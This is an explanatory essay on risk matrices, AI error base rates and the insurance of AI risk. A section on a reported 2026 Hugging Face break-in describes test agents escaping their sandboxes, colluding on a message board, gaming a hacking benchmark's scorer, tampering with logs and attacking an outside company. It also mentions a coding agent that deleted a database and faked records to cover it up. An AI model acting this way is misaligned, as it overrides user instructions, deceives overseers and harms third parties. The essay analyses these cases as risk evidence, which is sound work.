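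Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than chance. His example, as Vatanpour and colleagues explain it, uses a matrix with two rows and two columns. A hazard is "high" if both its frequency and its severity are high, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is. Now suppose that more severe hazards are less frequent, so that:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the bands meet at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 then has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. The matrix rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Random guessing would order about half of such pairs correctly, but the matrix gets every one wrong, because all the low hazards have risks between 0.125 and about 0.141, while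 all the medium ones are at or below 0.125.

Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated in this way. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management itself helps to create the correlation, because organisations work hardest to make severe accidents rare. An AI developer that has dealt with every failure it knows to be both frequent and severe will be left mostly with frequent small errors and rare large ones, like errors A and B.

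To see how much the problem matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. They took frequencies from public health data for 1987–1996 and assigned severities by judgement, in powers of ten. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. Range compression was severe, with calculated risks in the green (low-risk) cells ranging from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000. But the matrix did not rate any lower risk above a higher one until the researchers added four hypothetical infections along a curve fitted to the data. It rated two of these medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, and rated a real virus with a risk of 3 low.

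A negative correlation is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't guarantee that a matrix will do worse than chance. In Cox's example, every hazard lies on a line chosen to make the matrix fail. The infections were more scattered, and the worst had much higher risks than the rest, so even crude bands could identify them. The infection test was small and used judged severities, and it provides little evidence about hazards whose frequencies nobody has measured.

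### Money and ambiguous ratings

Cox also warns against using a matrix to decide how to spend a safety budget. Suppose an accident would cost 5 million dollars. One safeguard cuts its likelihood from 95% to 11% a year, which saves 4.2 million dollars a year on average. The hazard stays in row 4, so its score stays at 12. A second safeguard then cuts the likelihood from 11% to 9%, which saves only another 100,000 dollars a year on average but lowers the score to 9. A manager whose targets depend on the score would get credit only for the second safeguard. The matrix also leaves out what each safeguard costs, so even a perfect ranking of hazards wouldn't show where spending the next dollar would reduce risk the most.

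His remaining complaint is that two people can rate the same hazard differently, even if they agree on all the facts. This is particularly likely with general-purpose models, because the cost of an error varies so much. Suppose the water plant's model recommends a wrong valve setting five times a year. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mistake costs 20,000 dollars, and in the other one it contaminates the supply and costs 200 million. An analyst could reasonably enter this hazard in several ways:

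| What the analyst enters | Likelihood rank | Consequence rank | Ranks multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cost, 20,000 dollars | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Average cost, about 220,000 dollars | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Worst cost, with the frequency of all such errors | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Worst cost, with its own likelihood of 0.5% a year | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The third entry is an easy mistake to make, but it counts every wrong setting as a disaster. The first is probably the most natural and the most dangerous, because it leaves out the contamination that accounts for about 90% of the expected loss. A hazard like this needs at least two entries, one for the common outcome and one for the rare one. Together they form a short version of Kaplan and Garrick's list.

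### Cox's conditions for a valid matrix

If a matrix can't rank every hazard correctly, it should at least separate the worst hazards from the mildest. Cox turned this idea into three conditions. The 2009 Eight to Late blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them step by step.

Weak consistency requires every point in a red cell to have a higher expected loss than every point in a green cell, so a red cell and a green cell can't share an edge. Suppose they meet at a severity of 0.5 and both cover likelihoods from 0.33 to 0.67. A hazard near the top of the green cell could have a severity of 0.49 and a likelihood of 0.66, for an expected loss of 0.32. One near the bottom of the red cell could have a severity of 0.51 and a likelihood of 0.34, for an expected loss of only 0.17. A valid matrix therefore needs at least a third colour to separate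 red from green.

Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row, where likelihood is lowest, if that row reaches down to zero. A hazard in that row could be so unlikely that, however severe it is, its expected loss is lower than that of some hazard in the green bottom-left corner. The same argument applies to the left column, where severity is lowest.

Betweenness requires any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one to cross a cell that is neither colour, so that a small rise in likelihood and severity can't move a hazard straight from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can meet this condition.

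The idea behind consistent colouring is that hazards with equal expected losses should have the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve this, because lines of equal expected loss slope downwards across the grid while cell edges are vertical or horizontal. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green cells and allows inconsistencies in yellow ones.

Together the three conditions leave a designer almost no choice. The left column and the bottom row must be green, and the second column and second row can't be red. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one design remains:

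| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | green | yellow | red |
| Medium likelihood | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low likelihood | green | green | green |

This matrix is consistent but not very informative. It guarantees the order of two hazards only when one is red and the other green. A yellow hazard can have a lower expected loss than a green one or a higher expected loss than a red one. If hazards are equally likely to fall in any of the nine cells, about 12% of pairs have one red and one green hazard. A four-by-four matrix, with four red cells and seven green ones, raises this to about 22%.

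The green bottom row is a bigger problem for anyone worried about disasters. If the likelihood scale runs from 0 to 100% in three equal bands, everything below 33% is green, including a 30% chance of the worst loss on the scale. Green means only that the expected loss is below that of any red hazard. A manager who reads it as "acceptable", which is what green means in most organisations, would permanently ignore error B. A matrix that meets Cox's conditions has colours that agree with the formula, but it still isn't a safe guide to rare catastrophes.

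The theorem doesn't fully apply to the tenfold matrix because the matrix's bands don't reach zero. A hazard in row 1, column 5 has an expected loss of at least 10,000 dollars a year, while one in row 1, column 1 has at most 100, so a designer could colour the first cell red and the second green without contradiction. But to use the red cell, the analyst needs grounds for saying that the likelihood is at least 0.01% a year. For an accident that has never happened, "below 0.1%" may be all that anyone can defend.

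### Arbitrary scores in the oil industry

Few designers seem to follow Cox's rules. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel searched a database of oil and gas papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They narrowed these to 30 by keeping papers published since 2000 that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, then removing repeated examples. The matrices in all 30 broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight papers, a hazard in a yellow cell could have a higher expected loss than hazards in red cells.

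Their main example comes from an article on drilling. When a well loses fluid, three things can follow, and the matrix ranks them like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% | 1–5 million dollars | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Well-control problem | 10% | 5–20 million dollars | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Blowout | 5% | over 20 million dollars | 2 × 6 = 12 |

A company that followed the scores would deal with blowouts last. Yet a blowout that costs 250 million dollars has an expected loss of 12.5 million, at least six times that of either of the other hazards. Because the top band has no upper limit, a blowout that cost 50 billion dollars would get the same score. Thomas and colleagues give that figure as the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

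The ranking also depends on which end of the scale gets the number 1. Of the 30 papers, 25 gave higher numbers to worse hazards and five gave them lower numbers. Renumbering the drilling matrix from the other end, so that the lowest product is the most urgent, gives severe fluid loss 2 × 3 = 6, the well-control problem 4 × 2 = 8 and the blowout 5 × 1 = 5. The blowout moves from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them avoids this problem, because the hazard with the highest sum under one numbering has the lowest sum under the other, and the ranking stays the same.

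Thomas and colleagues then varied the width of the bands. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, says that a small change in these ranges could produce a large change in priorities. Adding the ranks doesn't solve this, because it reproduces the formula only if the bands on both axes grow by the same factor, and those on the drilling matrix don't.

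Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, found similarly unexplained weights in a US Army matrix, whose scores correspond to 0.4 times the likelihood rank plus 0.6 times the consequence rank. If each rank covered a tenfold range, these weights would make a tenfold increase in consequence count as much as a 32-fold increase in likelihood. Someone might well want that, but it is a judgement about how much worse large losses are, and Wall argues that the decision-maker should make it.

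None of this shows how many bad decisions matrices have caused. Thomas and colleagues chose papers that recommended the method, so their sample reflects what the industry's advocates considered good practice. The papers also contained too little data to measure how far the scores distorted the risks. But Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions.

### The case for keeping them

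Many defenders of matrices accept the mathematics but want to use matrices for something other than ranking. Vatanpour and colleagues think filling in a matrix can get operating staff talking about what could go wrong and how well they have prepared for it. They would let the result inform a decision but not determine it. Similarly, *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* describes treating red and green as indicators as good practice, although organisations often state them as firm rules. Even Thomas and colleagues concede that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any method that prompts some discussion of the risks helps.

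This defence is reasonable for a plant that would otherwise not discuss its hazards. It is weaker where a colour triggers an action, such as an audit or a board's approval, because the colour then determines the decision. Matrices can also err towards too much caution. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a chemical engineering paper, describes corporate matrices that rated rare but severe accidents too high and led to demands for safeguards that may not have been warranted. A designer who colours the whole right-hand column red avoids Cox's problem of disasters rated green, but may spend the budget on preventing accidents that are close to impossible.

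Better design can help with some of the faults Cox identified, and changing the labels is probably the easiest improvement. For *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021), Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues ran two randomised online experiments with a total of 2,699 people in the UK. They modelled their matrices on the country's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood band is five times as high as the one before. Participants answered 18 questions that required them to compare invented flood risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

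In the first experiment, people did not score significantly higher with a standard matrix than with a short paragraph of text. They did score higher with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, but only slightly. The second experiment compared bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with bands labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 out of 18 with the first set of labels and 10.4 with the second. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read those answers straight off the new labels. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers left those questions out.

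The new labels also make it valid to multiply the scores, although the experiment did not test this advantage. A rare catastrophe now scores 1 × 625 and a middling hazard 25 × 25, so both score 625. Multiplying the labels puts hazards in the same order as adding the ranks, but the labels also show the reader how large the steps are. Each cell still covers a 25-fold range of risk, and hazards near its edges can still end up in the wrong order. The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, and even with the better labels they got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. Sutherland and colleagues did not test colours, which may influence managers more than the numbers do.

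Narrower bands reduce range compression. If each likelihood and consequence band covered a factor of two, the risks of hazards in the same cell could differ at most fourfold. But an analyst who can't tell 1% from 5% has no basis for choosing between such narrow bands, and a wide band often accurately describes what the analyst knows. When the uncertainty covers several bands, a box drawn across several cells is more accurate than a single dot.

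Spacing the bands evenly on a logarithmic scale and adding the ranks also improves the poor resolution that Cox criticized. If hazards are equally likely to fall in any of the 25 cells of the tenfold matrix, about 61% of pairs have sums that differ by at least 2, so their order is certain, compared with Cox's 10%. This improvement disappears if hazards lie along the diagonal from rare catastrophes to frequent nuisances, because all their sums are then 6. A matrix with good bands and correct arithmetic can therefore separate large risks from small ones, but it can't rank error A against error B.

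Redesigning the grid does little to improve the ratings people put into it. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, examined matrices from industry and found signs that people cluster their likelihood ratings towards the middle of the scale and rate consequences too high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know the matrix in advance may bias their estimates, consciously or not. A sensible precaution is to ask experts for the likelihood and consequence first and have someone else place the hazard in the matrix. Alberta's scheme for drinking water partly follows this approach. It scores frequency and consequence numerically and uses the formula to place each risk, which Vatanpour and colleagues think probably prevents worse-than-random rankings.

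### A matrix for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed risk matrix for general-purpose AI, as part of a framework called "PRA for AI". Assessors trace how a model could cause harm, then place each outcome in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

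Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten, but the severity bands grow wider as the harm gets worse. Wisakanto and colleagues set the severity borders by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55 and so on) and rounding the results to 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. They chose this progression because they expect harm from AI to cascade through society. As a side effect, range compression is worst for the largest disasters. The second-highest band runs from 3.5 million to 500 million deaths, a factor of more than 140.

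The lookup table avoids multiplying ranks, so it doesn't automatically push rare catastrophes down. In the worst severity band, a ten-million-fold drop in likelihood lowers the level only from 9 to 6. But the levels cover enormous ranges. All of the following cells have level 6, with the world's population taken as 8 billion:

| Likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | 700–40,000 | 7–4,000 |
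| 0.1–1% | 40,000–3.5 million | 40–35,000 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 3.5–500 million | 350–500,000 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 3.5–500 million | 35–50,000 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | over 500 million | 50–8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | over 500 million | 5–800 |

Two hazards at level 6 can therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 in expected deaths, a thousand times the spread within one cell of the tenfold matrix. Although the table gives special treatment to the very worst outcomes, it can also rank an extreme disaster below a much smaller accident. A 12% chance of 1,000 deaths is level 7, with 120 expected deaths, while a 0.05% chance of 100 million deaths is level 6, with 50,000 expected deaths.

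The likelihood scale also has a gap near the bottom. The second-lowest band ends at 1 in 100 million and the lowest begins at 1 in a trillion, so a chance of 1 in a billion has no band. For a harm that kills over 500 million people, one of the neighbouring bands gives level 6 and the other gives level 0. Cox's betweenness condition is meant to prevent such jumps.

The framework deals better with Cox's complaint about ambiguous ratings. Assessors can give one scenario several pairs of severity and likelihood, so the wrong valve setting could have separate entries for its usual and its worst result. They must also write down their evidence and assumptions, and team members whose estimates differ widely must compare their reasons. Two teams may still disagree, but a reader can use these records to find out why.

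The summary report is less helpful for deciding what to fix, because it shows the highest level found for each group of abilities or harms. A developer who eliminates nine out of ten level-6 scenarios in a group will see no change in that figure. The framework also counts the scenarios in each cell, which would show the improvement. With that count and the limits of the bands, anyone can calculate a lowest and a highest expected loss for each scenario, as in the table above, and rank the scenarios whose ranges don't overlap. This is possible only when matrix entries have numerical ranges, but the EU's Code of Practice also accepts entries without them.

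## Why do new kinds of model error have no base rate?

The most convincing basis for placing a hazard in a likelihood band is a base rate. To calculate one, an analyst defines an event, counts how often it has happened, and divides by the number of times it could have happened. Using that rate to predict future events assumes that conditions will stay much the same.

Even a rare disaster can have a known base rate. About 1 patient in 10,000 died under anaesthetic in the 1970s, and about 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) traces part of this improvement to a scheme in which American anaesthetists and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims to learn what was going wrong. The death rate is a usable base rate because a death is unmistakable, hospitals count their operations, and one year's patients are much like the next year's. The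 claims alone could not have provided this rate, because they cover only operations that ended badly.

Error A at the water plant also has a base rate, 100 wrong doses in 10,000 recommendations. But somebody had to choose which recommendations to count. Statisticians call the chosen set of comparable cases a reference class, and the rate can depend heavily on it. Suppose the supplier updated the model in October, and it is now raining hard in November:

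| Reference class | Wrong doses | Recommendations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of this year's recommendations | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Those since the October update | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| Those made in heavy rain | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| Those made in heavy rain since the update | 0 | 20 | unknown |

The last row fits today's conditions best and has the least data. An operator could defend any of the other three rates, and the highest is 20 times the lowest. Car insurers face the same choice when they decide whether to group drivers by age, town or type of car, but they have millions of drivers, so even a narrow group has enough of them to estimate a rate.

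### Why general-purpose models make counting hard

An analyst can't count a kind of failure until somebody has thought of it, and users discover many kinds of model failure only after release. Trout and colleagues give the example of a Replit coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. Few people would have listed that failure on an error-recording form beforehand. Afterwards, an analyst can define it narrowly, which gives a sample of one, or count it as a case of "ignored an instruction", which gives a large sample in which nearly every case is harmless.

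The setting also makes the event harder to define. A model that misreads a table may spoil a school essay or recommend a dangerous dose of chlorine. If the event is "misread a table", the analyst can pool cases from many users, but the rate is a poor measure of harm. If the event is "harmed somebody", the rate also depends on safeguards, such as a filter or an alert operator. Safeguards differ a great deal even among similar products, so one company can't simply use another's rate. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models, the results varied dramatically although the models were about equally capable, and Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to safeguards.

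Conditions also change quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would be eight times as long by the end of a one-year insurance policy. They estimate that the cycle of developing a product, using it and learning from the results takes about eight months for AI agents, ten years for cars and 50 years for nuclear plants. They see the short cycle as an advantage because developers can correct mistakes sooner. That is true of frequent errors, but no model will stay in use long enough for the water plant to measure how often error B occurs.

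The past is an even poorer guide when attackers are involved, because they respond to defences. FAIR, the most mature method for quantifying cyber risk, estimates how often attackers strike, how often they succeed and how much each success costs. Jackson and colleagues point out that such methods were built for human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, and can't account for rapid changes in what attackers can do. Such a change came in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos models found exploitable flaws that had survived decades of expert review in every major operating system and web browser. A utility that had gone 20 years without an attack through one of those flaws had a real base rate, but only for attackers without such a model.

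### Incident counts without a denominator

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and these provide a numerator for a base rate. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2026 report from the research organisation RAND, uses two such collections. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) were deepfakes or other misinformation. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models, rather than anything a model did for a user.

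The two collections give such different pictures because each selects incidents differently. Journalists notice a fake video of a politician, and copyright owners can sue, but an operator who catches a wrong valve setting tells neither a journalist nor a lawyer. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, notes that companies that deploy AI rarely appear in the data, and the water plant is such a company. This could mean that deployers have few accidents or that few are reported.

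Neither collection records how often people used a model without incident. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) cites the broker WTW's estimate that AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The estimate doesn't show whether the average use became safer or more dangerous, because that depends on whether use grew faster than incidents.

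Trout and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator. They built one index of incidents from public databases, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, and another of usage from message counts, business spending and the volume of text models processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%. Over those two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold (4.5 × 4.5), so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

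This is the best evidence that AI is becoming safer per use, and it survived the sensitivity tests that Trout and colleagues ran. They also warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and that the indices lump together very different things. An invented example shows why the lumping matters. Suppose that office work causes 1 incident per million uses and industrial work causes 100, and that neither rate ever changes:

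| | First year | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Office uses | 9 million | 198 million |
| Office incidents | 9 | 198 |
| Industrial uses | 1 million | 2 million |
| Industrial incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million uses | 10.9 | about 2 |

The overall rate falls by about 80% because most of the growth is in office work, but nobody is any safer, and a waterworks can't assume that its own rate has fallen that much. The choice of unit can also make a rate fall without any gain in safety. An agent that works on one task for hours processes far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so incidents per word can fall while incidents per task stay the same.

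Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which had cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and there were several lawsuits over deaths. The trend is plausible, since people now trust models with more important work, but record losses are weak evidence for it. With four times as many incidents, the largest loss would probably be larger even if the typical incident were no worse.

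### Errors of unknown frequency and errors nobody has listed

Error B is a known error of unknown frequency. The operators can describe it, so they can search the logs for near misses, install a sensor to catch it, and run tests that put an upper limit on its rate. They can do none of this for an error that nobody has listed, because nobody knows what to search or test for.

An analyst can still estimate how often unlisted errors will turn up. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for the chance that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. That chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the plant's 100 wrong recommendations this year fall into 12 types, and four have occurred only once, the chance that the next wrong recommendation will be of a new type is about 4/100, or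 4%. The rule assumes that the model and its use stay the same, so an update to the model invalidates the estimate. Like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, the rule helps estimate the likelihood of new errors but not their consequences.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

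The isolation failed, and about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days working together on tricks to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's findings. Their likely motive was to find out how the scoring program worked.

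Earlier assessments had described most elements of the break-in. SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?* summarises METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report, which found that agents often cheated to raise their scores, exploited gaps in monitoring and could secretly start small unauthorised operations, but would not withstand a thorough investigation. Trout and colleagues, whose report came out in the same month as the break-in, list collusion between agents as a known type of failure. Their example of a multi-agent failure is a study in which two agents each recognised a scam and then agreed with each other instead of checking. The attack on another company by several hundred agents went far beyond that example, and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a surprise.

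So the break-in was only partly new, because it grew out of a familiar kind of error. A risk register written in June could have listed "agent cheats on a test" as frequent and minor, and "agent attacks an outside company" as severe and never observed. An analyst who multiplied likelihood by consequence for each entry separately would have missed that the first could lead to the second. Estimating the risk would have required the probability that cheating grows into an attack when many agents can communicate, which nobody had published.

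Even now the incident doesn't provide a base rate, because it isn't clear what to divide by. If the unit is the agent, about 700 out of 1,200 joined in, or 58%. But the agents influenced one another through the message board, so they are not 1,200 independent trials. If the unit is the test run, the rate is one in however many such runs OpenAI has carried out. The Decoder reports METR's view that outside researchers would need to search OpenAI's training data to learn how often similar incidents had occurred during training. There may therefore be a frequency that only OpenAI can calculate.

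The numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain as well. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, so a company that counts incidents by reading its agents' transcripts may count too few. Companies also have to look for incidents, and Anthropic did so only after the events at OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The number of known incidents of this kind rose that summer partly because people searched for them. An analyst must also decide whether the incidents at the two companies belong in the same class. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight, whereas OpenAI's agents had tried to alter logs.

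### How insurers have responded

Insurers offer a practical test of whether anyone can estimate these likelihoods, because they lose money if their estimates are wrong. For RAND's report, Romanosky and Robinson read the policy documents that American insurers file with state regulators, along with incident and lawsuit data and new state laws. Hinton describes three groups of insurers they found.

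Some insurers exclude AI risks from their policies. Since January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy wording for the American insurance industry, has offered optional clauses that remove cover for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that also applies to what a company says about its AI. A policy with this exclusion wouldn't cover a shareholder lawsuit over an executive exaggerating the abilities of the company's AI or disclosing too little about it.

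Other insurers explicitly cover some losses from AI. The largest group sells policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude these losses, so customers may learn only in court whether they are insured. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such "silent" policies, whose prices don't reflect the risk.

Exclusions appear to be spreading. A lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described a major shift, with insurers moving very quickly to limit their exposure. S&P Global, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that AIG, Great American and Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. But nobody seems to know how widespread the practice is. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty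 policies, yet RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. RAND also identified the silent group by elimination, and one insurer can belong to different groups for different types of policy.

An insurer may exclude AI risks without having tried and failed to estimate them. Trout and colleagues regard many exclusions as a sensible correction, since insurers priced older policies before AI agents existed. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a deeper problem. It cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of the nine traditional criteria for insurability and strained five more. CSIS considers the most basic failure to be insurers' inability to see which models their customers run or what they use them for.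 Without that information, an insurer has no denominator for an error rate, even among its own customers. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and warns that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

Some insurers do sell AI cover, which is evidence that at least some of these errors can be priced. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* describes three specialised products. Munich Re guarantees the performance of a customer's model. Armilla requires repeated checks of the model's quality. Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, focuses on the cost of lawsuits against companies that use generative AI. The first two suit errors like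 A, where the insurer can define poor performance, measure it and repeat the measurement after an update. Coalition's cover is narrower still and includes fraudulent payment instructions that use deepfakes.

An insurer can also cover an error like B without knowing how often it occurs, by limiting the payout. If a policy pays at most 5 million dollars, the insurer's expected loss from error B is 5,000 dollars a year, and still only 50,000 if the error is ten times as likely as the insurer thought. The city bears the rest of the loss, as it does when the plant's owner goes bankrupt. A policy is therefore weak evidence that somebody has estimated the risk of the whole loss.

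Trout and colleagues think insurers can do much better than this, and that companies could buy AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030. They propose calculating the expected loss from tests of each customer's system instead of past claims, adjusting it for safeguards and industry, and adding a charge for losses that could strike many customers at once. Insurers would also pool their incident data and get usage figures from the companies that supply the models, which would provide the numerator and denominator of a base rate. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear insurance as a precedent, saying that insurers priced accidents remarkably accurately in the 1970s with very little data. This is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades. The proposal also comes from interested parties. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence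 Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

### Why the same expected loss can cost more to insure

Premiums cover an insurer's losses in an average year, but the insurer also needs capital to cover bad years. The investors who provide this capital expect a return, which customers pay through their premiums. Two hazards with the same expected loss can therefore cost very different amounts to insure.

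Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 water plants in full. It must be able to pay every claim in 99.5% of years, and its investors want 10% a year on their capital. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, the figures are:

| What the insurer covers | Expected claims per year | Capital needed beyond that | Annual premium per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error A | 100 million dollars | 0.8 million dollars | 100,080 dollars |
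| Error B, known rate, independent plants | 100 million dollars | 300 million dollars | 130,000 dollars |
| Error B, uncertain rate, independent plants | 100 million dollars | 900 million dollars | 190,000 dollars |
| Error B, all plants at once | 100 million dollars | 99.9 billion dollars | 10.1 million dollars |

Error A happens about 100,000 times a year across the 1,000 plants, and the total hardly varies. Error B happens once a year on average, but to be safe in 99.5% of years the insurer has to be able to cover four. The losses differ only in their spread, and the wider spread for Error B adds 30% to the price.

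The third row shows how having no base rate affects the insurer. Here the insurer thinks there is a 90% chance that error B is half as common as in the second row and a 10% chance that it is 5.5 times as common. The average is the same, but the insurer must now be ready for ten accidents in a year. Selling more policies wouldn't reduce this uncertainty relative to the premiums, because if the estimate is too low for one plant, it is too low for all of them. The uncertainty would shrink as accident records accumulated, though. Ten years of records from a single plant would reveal almost nothing about error B, but an insurer covering 1,000 plants would probably notice within a year or two if accidents were happening 5.5 times a year. Pooling can therefore provide a base rate that no single plant could find, if the plants report their accidents and the model stays the same for long enough.

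The last row shows a flaw in a shared model. The 99.5% rule would not require any capital for this flaw, because the loss comes only once in 1,000 years on average and the rule leaves out anything rarer than one year in 200. The table therefore gives the capital the insurer would need to survive the loss. The premium is about 100 times the expected loss. Real AI products share models to some extent. Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers provide the models for more than 80% of business deployments. They propose that, for now, ordinary insurers exclude losses that start with a failure at the model's supplier.

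When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". The warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages. The company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is more informative because that loss has already happened, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*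 (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for it.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than 50 billion dollars. Above that, they expect almost no private cover and think governments would have to provide most of the money. The flaw in the last row of the table would cost 100 billion dollars, so the 1,000 plants probably couldn't buy full private cover for it, even at 10.1 million dollars each.

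## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

When incident data are missing, a plant can try to estimate its own base rate by testing the model before relying on it. The plant gives the model realistic situations, checks every recommendation and counts the dangerous ones. Suppose for now that there are no safeguards between the model and the water supply, so every dangerous recommendation is an error B. If the model passes every test, how low a failure rate does that demonstrate?

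Let p be the chance of failure in each test. The chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't rule out solves this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

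p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a surgeon who performs 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below 1 in 100. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember this rule when they read of a complication rate of zero.

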